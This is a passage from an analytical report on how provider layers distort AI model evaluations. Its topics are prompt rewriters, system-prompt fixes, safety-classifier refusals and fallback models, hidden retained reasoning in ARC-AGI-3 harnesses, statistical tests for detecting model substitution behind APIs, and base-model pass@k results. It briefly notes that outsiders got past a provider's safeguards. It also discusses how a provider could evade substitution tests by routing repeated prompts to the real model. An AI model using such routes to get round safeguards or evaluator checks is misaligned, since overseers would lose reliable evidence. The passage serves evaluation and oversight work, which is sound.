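Without a score from a test with rewriting off, a high score is almost no evidence of what the underlying image generator can do. With a rewriter, MiniMax-H3 scored 98.3%, slightly higher than GPT-Image-2.5, but it scored only 1.4% without one. GPT-Image-2.5 might have the same weakness, or it might be able to do the arithmetic while it generates the image. Chu and colleagues think its success depends on a language model. Their other findings make this likely, but their evidence for this system comes from documentation and analogy.

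OpenAI's documentation is less clear than Chu and colleagues suggest. They cite its statement that a language model revises the prompt in the image generation tool, which does appear on OpenAI's *Image generation* page for that tool. But the tool is only one of two ways to reach the model. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, customers could also call GPT Image 2.5 directly, without choosing a language model. Chu and colleagues don't say which route they used.

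It is unclear whether the direct route involves any rewriting. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* lists settings for model, quality, size and background, but none for rewriting. On this route, OpenAI returns a revised prompt only for DALL-E 3. That could mean there is no rewriting for other models, or that customers can't see it. Microsoft says that in its own version of the service, prompt transformation isn't available for models that don't return the revised prompt, which suggests there is no rewriting. If so, an evaluator could run a deletion test on GPT Image 2.5 by taking the revised prompt from the tool, deleting the answer and sending the rest by the direct route. But OpenAI would have to confirm that nothing else alters the prompt before it reaches the model.

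Google's *Nano Banana image generation* page says that Gemini 3 Pro Image uses advanced reasoning, called "Thinking", to follow complex instructions. According to Chu and colleagues, Gemini's image models always reason in text before they draw. If the same trained model both reasons and draws, the reasoning is arguably part of the underlying model and not a provider layer, and there may be no meaningful "unrevised" version to ask for. An evaluator would then want to read the reasoning, as Chu and colleagues did with SenseNova.

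Alibaba's services are more open, although they also rewrite prompts by default. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Image Edit API reference* includes a setting to turn rewriting off, but the reply it documents doesn't include the rewritten prompt. For text-to-image generation, Alibaba Cloud's *千问-文生图API参考* says that customers can get the rewritten prompt through the asynchronous interface, where they submit a job and collect the result later. In its example, the rewriter adds a wooden floor, a half-open window and several potted plants to a one-line request for a cheerful orange cat. The page recommends turning rewriting off for closer control of the details. Rewriting is still on by default in the newer Qwen-Image-3.0, according to the *prompt extension* guide from Runware, which resells access to the model. In Runware's example, the rewriter added a lighthouse and a name for one of the boats to the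 prompt "a fishing harbour at dawn".

| Interface | Can customers turn rewriting off? | Can they see the rewritten prompt? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, image editing | Yes, on by default | No | Alibaba Cloud |
| Qwen text-to-image | Yes, on by default | Only through the asynchronous interface | Alibaba Cloud |
| Wan 3.0, video | Yes | Not reported | Chu and colleagues |
| GPT Image through OpenAI's image tool | No setting listed | Yes | OpenAI |
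| GPT Image called directly | No setting listed, and unclear whether rewriting happens | No | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | No | No separate rewrite, as the model reasons in text first | Chu and colleagues |

An evaluator needs both permissions to do what Chu and colleagues did with the open models. With Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, they could measure how much the rewriter contributed but couldn't edit its prompt, so they have no deletion result. Customers using OpenAI's tool can read the rewritten prompt but have no setting to turn rewriting off.

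### Whether each model should have its own rewriter

In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the Boogu Team, which released an open image generator that year, argues that each model in a comparison should get a prompt adapted to it, normally by a rewriter built for that model. The team calls comparing two models with an identical prompt "often unfair" because developers train image models on captions written in different styles. A prompt may closely resemble one model's training captions and look nothing like the other's, in which case the test partly measures which model happened to suit the prompt. With the team's own model, two Chinese prompts for a dragon and a phoenix that differed by one character but had the same meaning produced markedly different pictures.

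The Boogu Team also wants the rewriter to do the reasoning. If a user asks for "the result of 7 × 8", the rewriter is supposed to work out the number before the generator starts. The team says that in a system combining understanding and generation, neither part can be evaluated in isolation. By that reasoning, Chu and colleagues removed a necessary part of the system and then reported that the system didn't work.

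For someone choosing a product, the Boogu Team is right, because customers get the rewriter with the generator and care about the picture, not which component did the multiplication. The same is true for a safety test of what the finished product lets through.

The objection is weaker against the prompt_extend comparison, which compares each model with itself. The zeros may still have occurred because the fixed instruction was phrased in a way these models weren't used to. The deletion test largely answers that concern, because it used a detailed rewritten prompt, often from the model's official rewriter, and removed only the answer. It didn't cover Alibaba's three systems, so the possibility remains open for them.

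If the question is what the generator itself can do, the fairness argument supports adapting the prompts but gives no reason for the provider to hide the changes. With the rewriter off, an evaluator can write prompts in the style each model prefers and record exactly what each one received. The evaluator can also separately test two skills that the product score combines, working out which text to write and writing it correctly. FLUX.3-klein couldn't work out which word to write, but when Chu and colleagues gave it a little training in writing supplied text and put the answer in the prompt, it wrote the answer correctly 99% of the time.

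In the Boogu Team's tests, rewriting prompts raised some scores and lowered others. On Qwen-Image-Bench, a general test of image quality, the rewriter raised the base model's score on Chinese prompts from 50.96 to 53.57. On GenEval, which checks whether objects appear as requested, the fast version of the model got better at colours with the rewriter, but its score for placing objects in the right position fell from 0.86 to 0.70. The team says that a well-designed rewriter leaves clear prompts alone, and that rewriting "can only help and never hurt". A drop that large is hard to reconcile with that claim, even though the team fairly objects that GenEval's rankings don't match human preferences.

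The rewriter also deliberately changes unsafe prompts, however clear they are. To measure the effect of its special routines for different kinds of prompt, the team had people compare pairs of pictures and calculated

(wins + ties) / (losses + ties),

where a value above 1 means that the routine beat the baseline. For unsafe prompts the value was below 1. The team expected this, because the rewriter removes the unsafe content and the picture then no longer matches the request. If an evaluator wanted to know whether the generator could produce such pictures, testing it with its own rewriter would mean that the generator never received the request.

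## Language models tested through public interfaces

Prompt rewriting is a smaller problem for language models than for image generators. A few text products, such as deep research, rewrite prompts, but hidden system prompts, refusals, switches to another model and the provider's handling of long conversations distort tests of language models more. In 2026 these factors shifted published scores by between a fraction of a percentage point and 80 points, with no change to the model weights.

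### A repair in the system prompt

A system prompt can hide a weakness that remains in the model. Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. In the safety document for both, Anthropic reported that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and could improve in some areas of child safety. Updates to the Claude app's system prompt largely dealt with these problems, and the company said it was working to fix them in later models through training.

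An evaluator who tests the app will therefore see the repaired behaviour. API customers don't get the app's system prompt, so they probably get the behaviour that worried Anthropic. Each test result is accurate for the product tested, but the app result isn't evidence that training solved the problem, and it could change whenever Anthropic edits the prompt.

### Refusals that a test script can miss

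Anthropic's API documentation distinguishes three kinds of refusal, and the software running a test receives a different response for each. When input fails a validation check, the API returns an error code. When a classifier stops a request, the API returns the refusal marker described earlier. When the model declines, the API returns the refusal as ordinary text with no marker.

Classifier refusals are easy to miscount. They have the same status code as a successful answer, so Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates will not detect them. If the classifier acts before the model writes anything, the answer is empty, and a script that grades only the text will mark it wrong. A human or another model has to read the answers to identify the model's own refusals. The distinction matters because only the model's own refusals are evidence of how the underlying model tends to behave.

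Evaluators also cannot always tell in advance which tasks a classifier will stop. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its own data-analysis benchmarks and found that, on several of them, most refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) and run four commands. Some of these refusals probably depended on what the model read in the data files, not on how the task was worded. A weaker model that gave up sooner might never have got far enough to trigger the classifier.

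The classifiers also change after release. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote that classifier's rules. After outsiders got past the original safeguards, the company also added a cyber classifier, which it acknowledged flagged harmless coding requests more often. The same weights could therefore have scored higher in biology and lower in coding a few weeks later.

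Anthropic gave a security argument for its hidden limits on AI research, which it withdrew after protests. In the statement that Willison quotes, the company says that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, and making them robust takes time. That is true, since attackers can learn something about where the limit is from every visible refusal. But evaluators need the same information to know which answers to count.

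### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A provider layer can also make a model look much better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games, each using a different harness. The best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

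With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, which ARC Prize can read. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's system preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot see. It also condenses long conversations (compaction) so that the model can keep building on earlier work. The figures below, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

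| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

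The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to 80 points at low effort. The effort setting made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, but it changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness. More effort did not always raise the score there, as the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

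The likely reason is that in the Standard harness, Astra loses anything it works out but doesn't write down, and has to work it out again. This would also explain why, across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score for like-for-like comparisons because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The interface supplies everything needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to remember, so a model can't score higher because its developer built a better memory system around it. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage without such help. It uses the Provider Adapter score to measure separately how well a model performs with the features its provider designed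 for it, and now publishes both scores with labels.

The scores soon circulated without their harness labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread, which TNW had also published, was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored only 62.7%. About 55 of the 92 points between the two figures therefore remain when both models use the same harness, and the other 37 come from the change of harness.

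OpenAI had complained about the test conditions before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled by Sol's low scores because the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. When OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

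For a capability evaluation, OpenAI has the better argument. A system that customers can use scored 99.9%, and if the games had tested a dangerous skill, an evaluator who reported only 62.7% would have seriously understated the danger. ARC Prize's choice makes sense for ranking models. But the Provider Adapter score requires more trust in OpenAI. Chu and colleagues could delete the answer from a rewritten image prompt to see which component had supplied it, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the retained reasoning, because they can't read it. There is no sign that OpenAI added anything to that reasoning, but an evaluator who wanted to check would need to see it, or at least be able to turn the two features on separately.

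### Scores that belong to two models

When a classifier stops a request, API customers can have Anthropic send it to a substitute model, as described earlier. Few leaderboard readers would know the details that then determine how closely the result reflects the model under test.

In the default mode, Anthropic chooses the substitute model based on the original model and the category of the refusal. It doesn't publish the full routing for each model. If the substitute is overloaded, the customer gets the refusal instead, so a large test run can contain both substitute answers and refusals. If the switch happens in the middle of a streamed answer, the substitute doesn't receive the original model's reasoning. The usage record lists each attempt, so an evaluator who checks it can reconstruct what happened. Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK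 AISI), lets evaluators name the substitutes themselves.

In February 2026, OpenAI began diverting some Codex requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. Its documentation said that the command-line version of Codex would notify users when this happened, that other versions would do so later, and that request logs would show which model had responded. Until the other versions added the notice, evaluators using them would have had to check the logs.

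Testing companies have handled fallback in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combined Intelligence Index, counts the substitute model's answers. It tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the substitute, and the switch occurred in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It tested Fable 5.1 with the default routing to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and the substitutes produced about 4% of the output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These figures don't show that blocking became less common, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of output tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested Opus 5 with fallback on.

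The company's entry for a later model is titled "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". "Max" is the effort setting, and "with fallback" presumably means the same arrangement as for the earlier models. The score therefore measures Opus 5.5 together with whichever models replaced it, not Opus 5.5 alone. The label is accurate, and the combined score is a reasonable measure for customers who would leave fallback on.

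Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page reports benchmark results that handle safeguard interventions in two ways. For most benchmarks, the model ran with its production safeguards on. Opus 4.8 completed the cyber tasks that the safeguards stopped, and Opus 5 completed the stopped tasks in biology and AI development. Anthropic says this probably lowered the scores. The software company Zapier ran one benchmark, AutomationBench, without substitute models and counted every intervention as a failure.

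Vals AI, another testing company, published scores under both conventions, and comparing them shows how much the choice affects the scores. The Fable 5 figures in the table come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, and the others come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Benchmark | Model | Substitute's answers counted | Blocked tasks counted as failures |
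|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (combined score) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (combined score) | Fable 5.1 | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The combined score barely changes, because most of its tasks never trigger a classifier. On GPQA Diamond, the same choice moves Fable 5 from second place to 94th. GPQA Diamond's science questions are closer to the subjects safety evaluators care about, so the combined score would be a poor guide to how much fallback affects their work.

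Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched models automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer. The evaluators who ran Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have given the company the private test questions.

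### What 40 refusals leave unknown

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks. A classifier stops 40, and the model solves 30 of the other 60. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the score is 30%. But the model might have failed all 40 of the blocked tasks or solved all of them, so its true score on the full set could be anything from 30 to 70%. In general, if there are *n* tasks, *r* refusals and *s* solved tasks, the limits are

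*s*/*n* and (*s* + *r*)/*n*.

Unlike a confidence interval, the gap between these limits does not narrow just because the evaluator adds tasks. It stays at 40 points if the classifier keeps blocking 40% of them.

It is tempting to drop the refusals and report 30 out of 60, or 50%. That is correct only if the model would have solved half of the blocked tasks as well. If it would have solved a share *h* of them, its true score is

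0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × *h*,

which is 34% when *h* is 10% and 66% when *h* is 90%.

*h* is likely to differ from 50% because classifiers are designed to block the most hazardous tasks. Writing a working exploit is usually harder than explaining what an exploit is, which would make *h* low. But Anthropic sets its safeguards for each model and subject according to the model's capability, so the strictest blocking may occur in the subjects where the model is strongest, which would make *h* high. The evaluator can't tell from the scores which effect is larger.

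A correct average could still mislead a safety evaluator. If the 40 blocked tasks are the dangerous ones, the evaluator has learned that the model can do half of the harmless tasks but has no evidence about the tasks that prompted the test.

SRE Bench is a real example with even wider limits. Of its 262 tasks, 195 needed help from a substitute. The scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the remaining 67, or 42%. Its score on all 262 tasks without a substitute could therefore be anywhere from 10.7% (28/262) to 85.1% (223/262, if it solved all 195 blocked tasks). The published score of 22.90% counts 60 solved tasks, including those solved with a substitute's help. If Fable 5.1 would have done at least as well on the blocked tasks as the older models did, which seems a fair assumption, 22.90% becomes the lower limit, but that still leaves a range of 62 points.

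When a tester publishes only a score that combines two models' answers, the range of possible scores for the tested model is wider than refusals alone would make it. Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and switched to Opus 4.8 on 9% of tasks. Opus 4.8 could have supplied anywhere from none to nine of the 53 points, and Fable 5 might have solved all or none of the switched questions itself. Fable 5's own score could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 62%, a range twice the refusal rate. Publishing each model's results separately would cut the range in half.

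Evaluators can sometimes check whether the blocked tasks were unusually hard by giving the same tasks to a model that the classifier doesn't affect. Agents' Last Exam allows a rough version of this check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, and 24.0% overall, so the blocked tasks were about as hard as the rest, at least for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's 22.8% on the tasks it completed by itself may therefore be a decent estimate for the whole set. But Agents' Last Exam covers many kinds of work, and its blocked tasks included science questions that the safeguards flagged as cybersecurity or biology. In a test of exploit writing, GPT-5.5 might refuse too, and tasks that are equally hard for one model may not be for another. Running the blocked tasks with the classifiers off is more reliable.

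### Testing which model an endpoint serves

Evaluators can rely less on the provider to report a switch if they use statistical tests to compare an API's outputs with those from a copy of the model they trust. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a method for this. It focuses mainly on companies that host other developers' models and might alter them to save money or add features, for example by storing the weights less precisely.

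The evaluator sends the same prompts many times to the API and to the trusted copy, and then measures how alike the replies are. In the version that worked well, the similarity *k* of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which their text matches. Let *y* and *y*′ be independent replies from the API, and *z* and *z*′ independent replies from the trusted copy. The test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, estimates

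MMD² = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where E means the average over many replies. If both sources serve the same model in the same way, replies from different sources are as alike as replies from one source, and the result is zero.

Suppose, for example, that every reply is a single word, and *k* is 1 if two replies match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy returns "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the API returns each half the time. Two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the API with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The statistic is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

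With a limited number of replies, the estimate will rarely be exactly zero even when the models are the same. To find out how large it gets by chance, the evaluator can pool the replies, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the estimate, repeating this many times. If the original estimate is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the evaluator concludes that the sources differ.

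With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, so it typically detected a real change about three times in four. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried it on 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. A different setting can also change the outputs, so this doesn't prove that the providers cheated, but customers using those endpoints weren't getting Meta's model as released.

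The test is much weaker when only some requests go to another model. If the provider diverts a random share *f* of requests, MMD² falls to *f*² times what it would be if every request were diverted. At 10%, it falls to a hundredth, and the evaluator needs very roughly a hundred times as many samples to detect the substitution. Cai and colleagues (2025) examined this and other kinds of substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They concluded that tests based on text need many queries and miss subtle changes. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each word is more sensitive, but in a commercial system the same model doesn't produce exactly the same probabilities every time. They recommend secure hardware that can certify which model it is running.

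Later methods address some of these weaknesses. A provider that wanted to deceive evaluators could look for the same prompt arriving ten times and send those requests to the real model. To avoid this, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) needs only one API reply per prompt. Each reply is scored and ranked among many replies to the same prompt from a trusted local copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common across prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and tracks its probability. If the API reveals probabilities, this method can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at very low cost.

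All of these tests detect only whether two sources differ, so their results depend on a reliable reference. Anyone can download Llama's weights and run a trusted copy, but nobody outside the developer can do that with Claude or GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who takes reference samples from the same public API is comparing the product with itself, and won't detect a hidden system prompt that was present both times. Tracking an API over time, as Chauvin and colleagues do, has the same limit: it reveals changes since the first measurement, but not whether that measurement came from the underlying model.

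The choice of prompts makes this harder for safety evaluators. Anthropic's classifiers do not affect most ordinary prompts, so an endpoint could pass the test on encyclopedia articles and still divert every question about virology. To detect this statistically, the evaluator would have to test with the virology questions and compare the answers with a trusted set from the model with its classifiers off. Only the developer can supply that set, and a developer willing to do so could instead let the evaluator use the model without the classifiers.

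## Published base models

Evaluators depend less on the developer when a model is open-weight (its weights are public), because they can run it themselves and know exactly what input it receives. Some developers also publish the pretrained base model, which makes it possible to see what an evaluator would learn if the demand for "base model behaviour" were taken literally.

Alibaba published base versions of its Qwen2.5 models in several sizes, and Meta did the same for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek later published a base version of V3, and Alibaba did so for some of its Qwen3 models. Open weights don't guarantee a base model, because a developer can publish only the finished version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer no base version of Claude, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini to download. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading labs keep even their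 older models closed, partly because they fear that competitors would train smaller models to copy them. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* notes that the top American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese models are mostly open.

### Getting an answer out of a base model

A base model continues text, so an evaluator has to write a prompt that the answer would naturally follow. Evaluators usually put a few solved problems before the new one (few-shot prompting). The score then depends partly on which examples they chose.

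A base model's score also depends on the answer format. A grading script checks for the final answer in a particular place, but a base model may solve the problem, put the answer somewhere else and carry on with an unrelated exercise. The format affects even finished models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used the developer's recommended answer-format prompt. Without it, the model's maths scores were 5 to 10% lower.

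The sampling settings matter too. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions that had further training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). When they raised the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, above 1.0, the base model got worse while the trained version stayed fairly stable. They used 0.6 for both and left out the solved examples so that both versions received the same prompt. The base models then often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies, but usually produced some good ones over many attempts.

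### Counting attempts

The measure for this is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The evaluator generates *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the correct ones, *c*. The estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all failures.

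A cyber test from July 2026 gives a simple example. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, a finished model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the attack once, so *n* = 10 and *c* = 1. For a single attempt, pass@1 is 1 − 9/10, or 10%. For five attempts it is

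1 − C(9, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 126/252 = 50%.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but finished in one of ten attempts, which the average alone does not show. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 2% to 40%, so its chance of finishing at least once in five attempts could be under 10% or over 90%.

The evaluator averages pass@*k* over all the problems in a test. When *k* is large, a model can score well on problems it rarely solves. If it solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

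### Base models against trained ones

Yue and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model new abilities or makes better use of those the base model already had. In RLVR, the model attempts many problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes text that led to correct answers more likely. Much of models' recent progress in maths and programming comes from this method.

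"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. For maths, it used the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on six benchmarks with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

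They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it at several stages. The Omni-MATH column covers 821 problems that they kept out of the training.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
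| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With one attempt per problem, training nearly tripled the score on Omni-MATH. Some of that gain may come from learning to give answers in a form the grader accepts, since the base model had no examples to follow. With 256 attempts, the trained model scored 5.2 points lower than the base model, a difference of about 43 problems.

Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. With 256 attempts per problem, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on MATH500, and three of the six beat it on the Omni-MATH test problems. Most of these differences are only a few problems, but the results don't support the claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. The clearer finding is that the trained model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts as training went on.

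On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are a concern. 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which the model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found valid reasoning for five of six problems with the base model, excluding a seventh that was ambiguous, and for four of six with the trained model.

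The grading of the base-model solutions may have been lenient. One of the two solutions printed as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the solution reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound at that point, but this isn't a clean example of a base model reasoning through a hard problem.

The coding and image experiments supported the same conclusion. However, the coding models had already received instruction training or learned from a stronger model before reinforcement learning started, so the coding results are evidence about reinforcement learning, not about base models.

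### Why the curves cross

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 10% of the time each, and after training it solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 10%. With seven attempts, the base model averages 52% (1 − 0.9⁷), while the trained model can't exceed 50% with any number of attempts because it never solves B.

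According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps if the model's most common answer is correct, and does harm if the correct answer is among the model's replies but isn't the most common one. The paper recommends that developers report which problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves, since the final score doesn't show them.

Other researchers have reported that the trained model stays ahead if training continues long enough. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem to reconcile that result with Yue and colleagues'. Roughly, the base model must overtake the trained model if training reduces success on a sizable group of hard problems that the base model rarely solves, and it does not overtake if training leaves success on those problems unchanged. Both results can therefore be right for the models tested.

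### New abilities, or rare ones made common

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained model's reasoning stays within the limits of the base model. To support this, they measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions and found those solutions quite typical of the base model's better replies, though they checked only two AIME problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies most directly, by following individual problems through training. Some problems that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts at the start became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones. In another experiment in the paper, training only on problems with no successes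 in eight attempts raised the score at 256 attempts above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice on problems a model can solve can help it solve ones it previously couldn't. If a solution takes *L* steps and the model gets each step right with probability *q*, the whole solution is right with probability *q*^*L*. With 50 steps and *q* at 80%, that is about 1 in 70,000, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises *q* to 95%, the chance rises to about 1 in 13. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

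Much of the disagreement is about what should count as a new ability. If a model fails a problem 256 times, its success rate is probably below about 1.2%, but it could still be above zero. If the true rate is 0.1%, another 256 attempts will find a solution 23% of the time without any training. So some problems that seem to become solvable through training may have been solvable before it. A base model also gives almost any text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues accept that random words would eventually produce a correct solution. They limited the number of attempts to what they considered realistic, but a different limit would change whether some problems count as solvable.

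*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of training depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Training makes existing successes more frequent and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which is closer to Yue and colleagues, reports that in arithmetic, training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represents reasoning errors internally.

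The survey's position seems the most reasonable. Yue and colleagues studied models of at most 32 billion parameters, trained by rewarding single answers. They themselves suggest that longer training, or training in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns, might produce new abilities. Their result shouldn't be assumed to hold for the largest models of 2026.

### What a safety evaluator would gain

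Testing a base model many times on each problem can reveal abilities that an evaluator would miss by running the finished model once. On Omni-MATH, the fully trained Qwen model solved 28% of the problems in one attempt, while the base model solved 69% when given up to 256 attempts at each.

But the evaluator could have found this out without the base model. The trained model reached 64% with 256 attempts, which closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap. The number of attempts mattered far more than the choice of model. An evaluator with a limited budget would do better to ask for enough attempts on the trained model, with no classifier cutting them off, than to ask for the base model.

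Someone could also do more with the finished model than with its base model. In the same study, a model trained on the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Tools and a good harness widen the gap, as the two GPT-6 Astra scores showed, and a base model can't make much use of them because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. If an evaluator found that a base model could not carry out a cyberattack, that would be weak evidence that the product built on it couldn't either.

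The value of repeated attempts also depends on whether someone can identify the one that works. Yue and colleagues use pass@*k* to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical value. An attacker can run 256 exploits against a copy of the target and see which one works. Someone with 256 different laboratory protocols can't test them as easily, so the success rate of a single attempt is a better measure of how useful the model is to them. Training has raised that rate a great deal, so testing a base model is likely to understate how dangerous the finished model is, especially in biology.

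The remaining advantage of a base model is that it has not been trained to refuse, but neither has a helpful-only model, which also follows instructions.

### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and tested the model on its own cloud servers. NIST (2026) published the results a month after the release. CAISI did not use Z.ai's API, and it warns that tests through an API could give different results, especially for safeguards.

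Because CAISI ran the model without a provider, it had to make the provider's choices itself. It used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers, and it followed the developer's recommended settings, including the system prompt. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI reached the closed American models through APIs. For the capability tests, it used versions of those models that the public can't get, with the classifiers and similar safeguards disabled.

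| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
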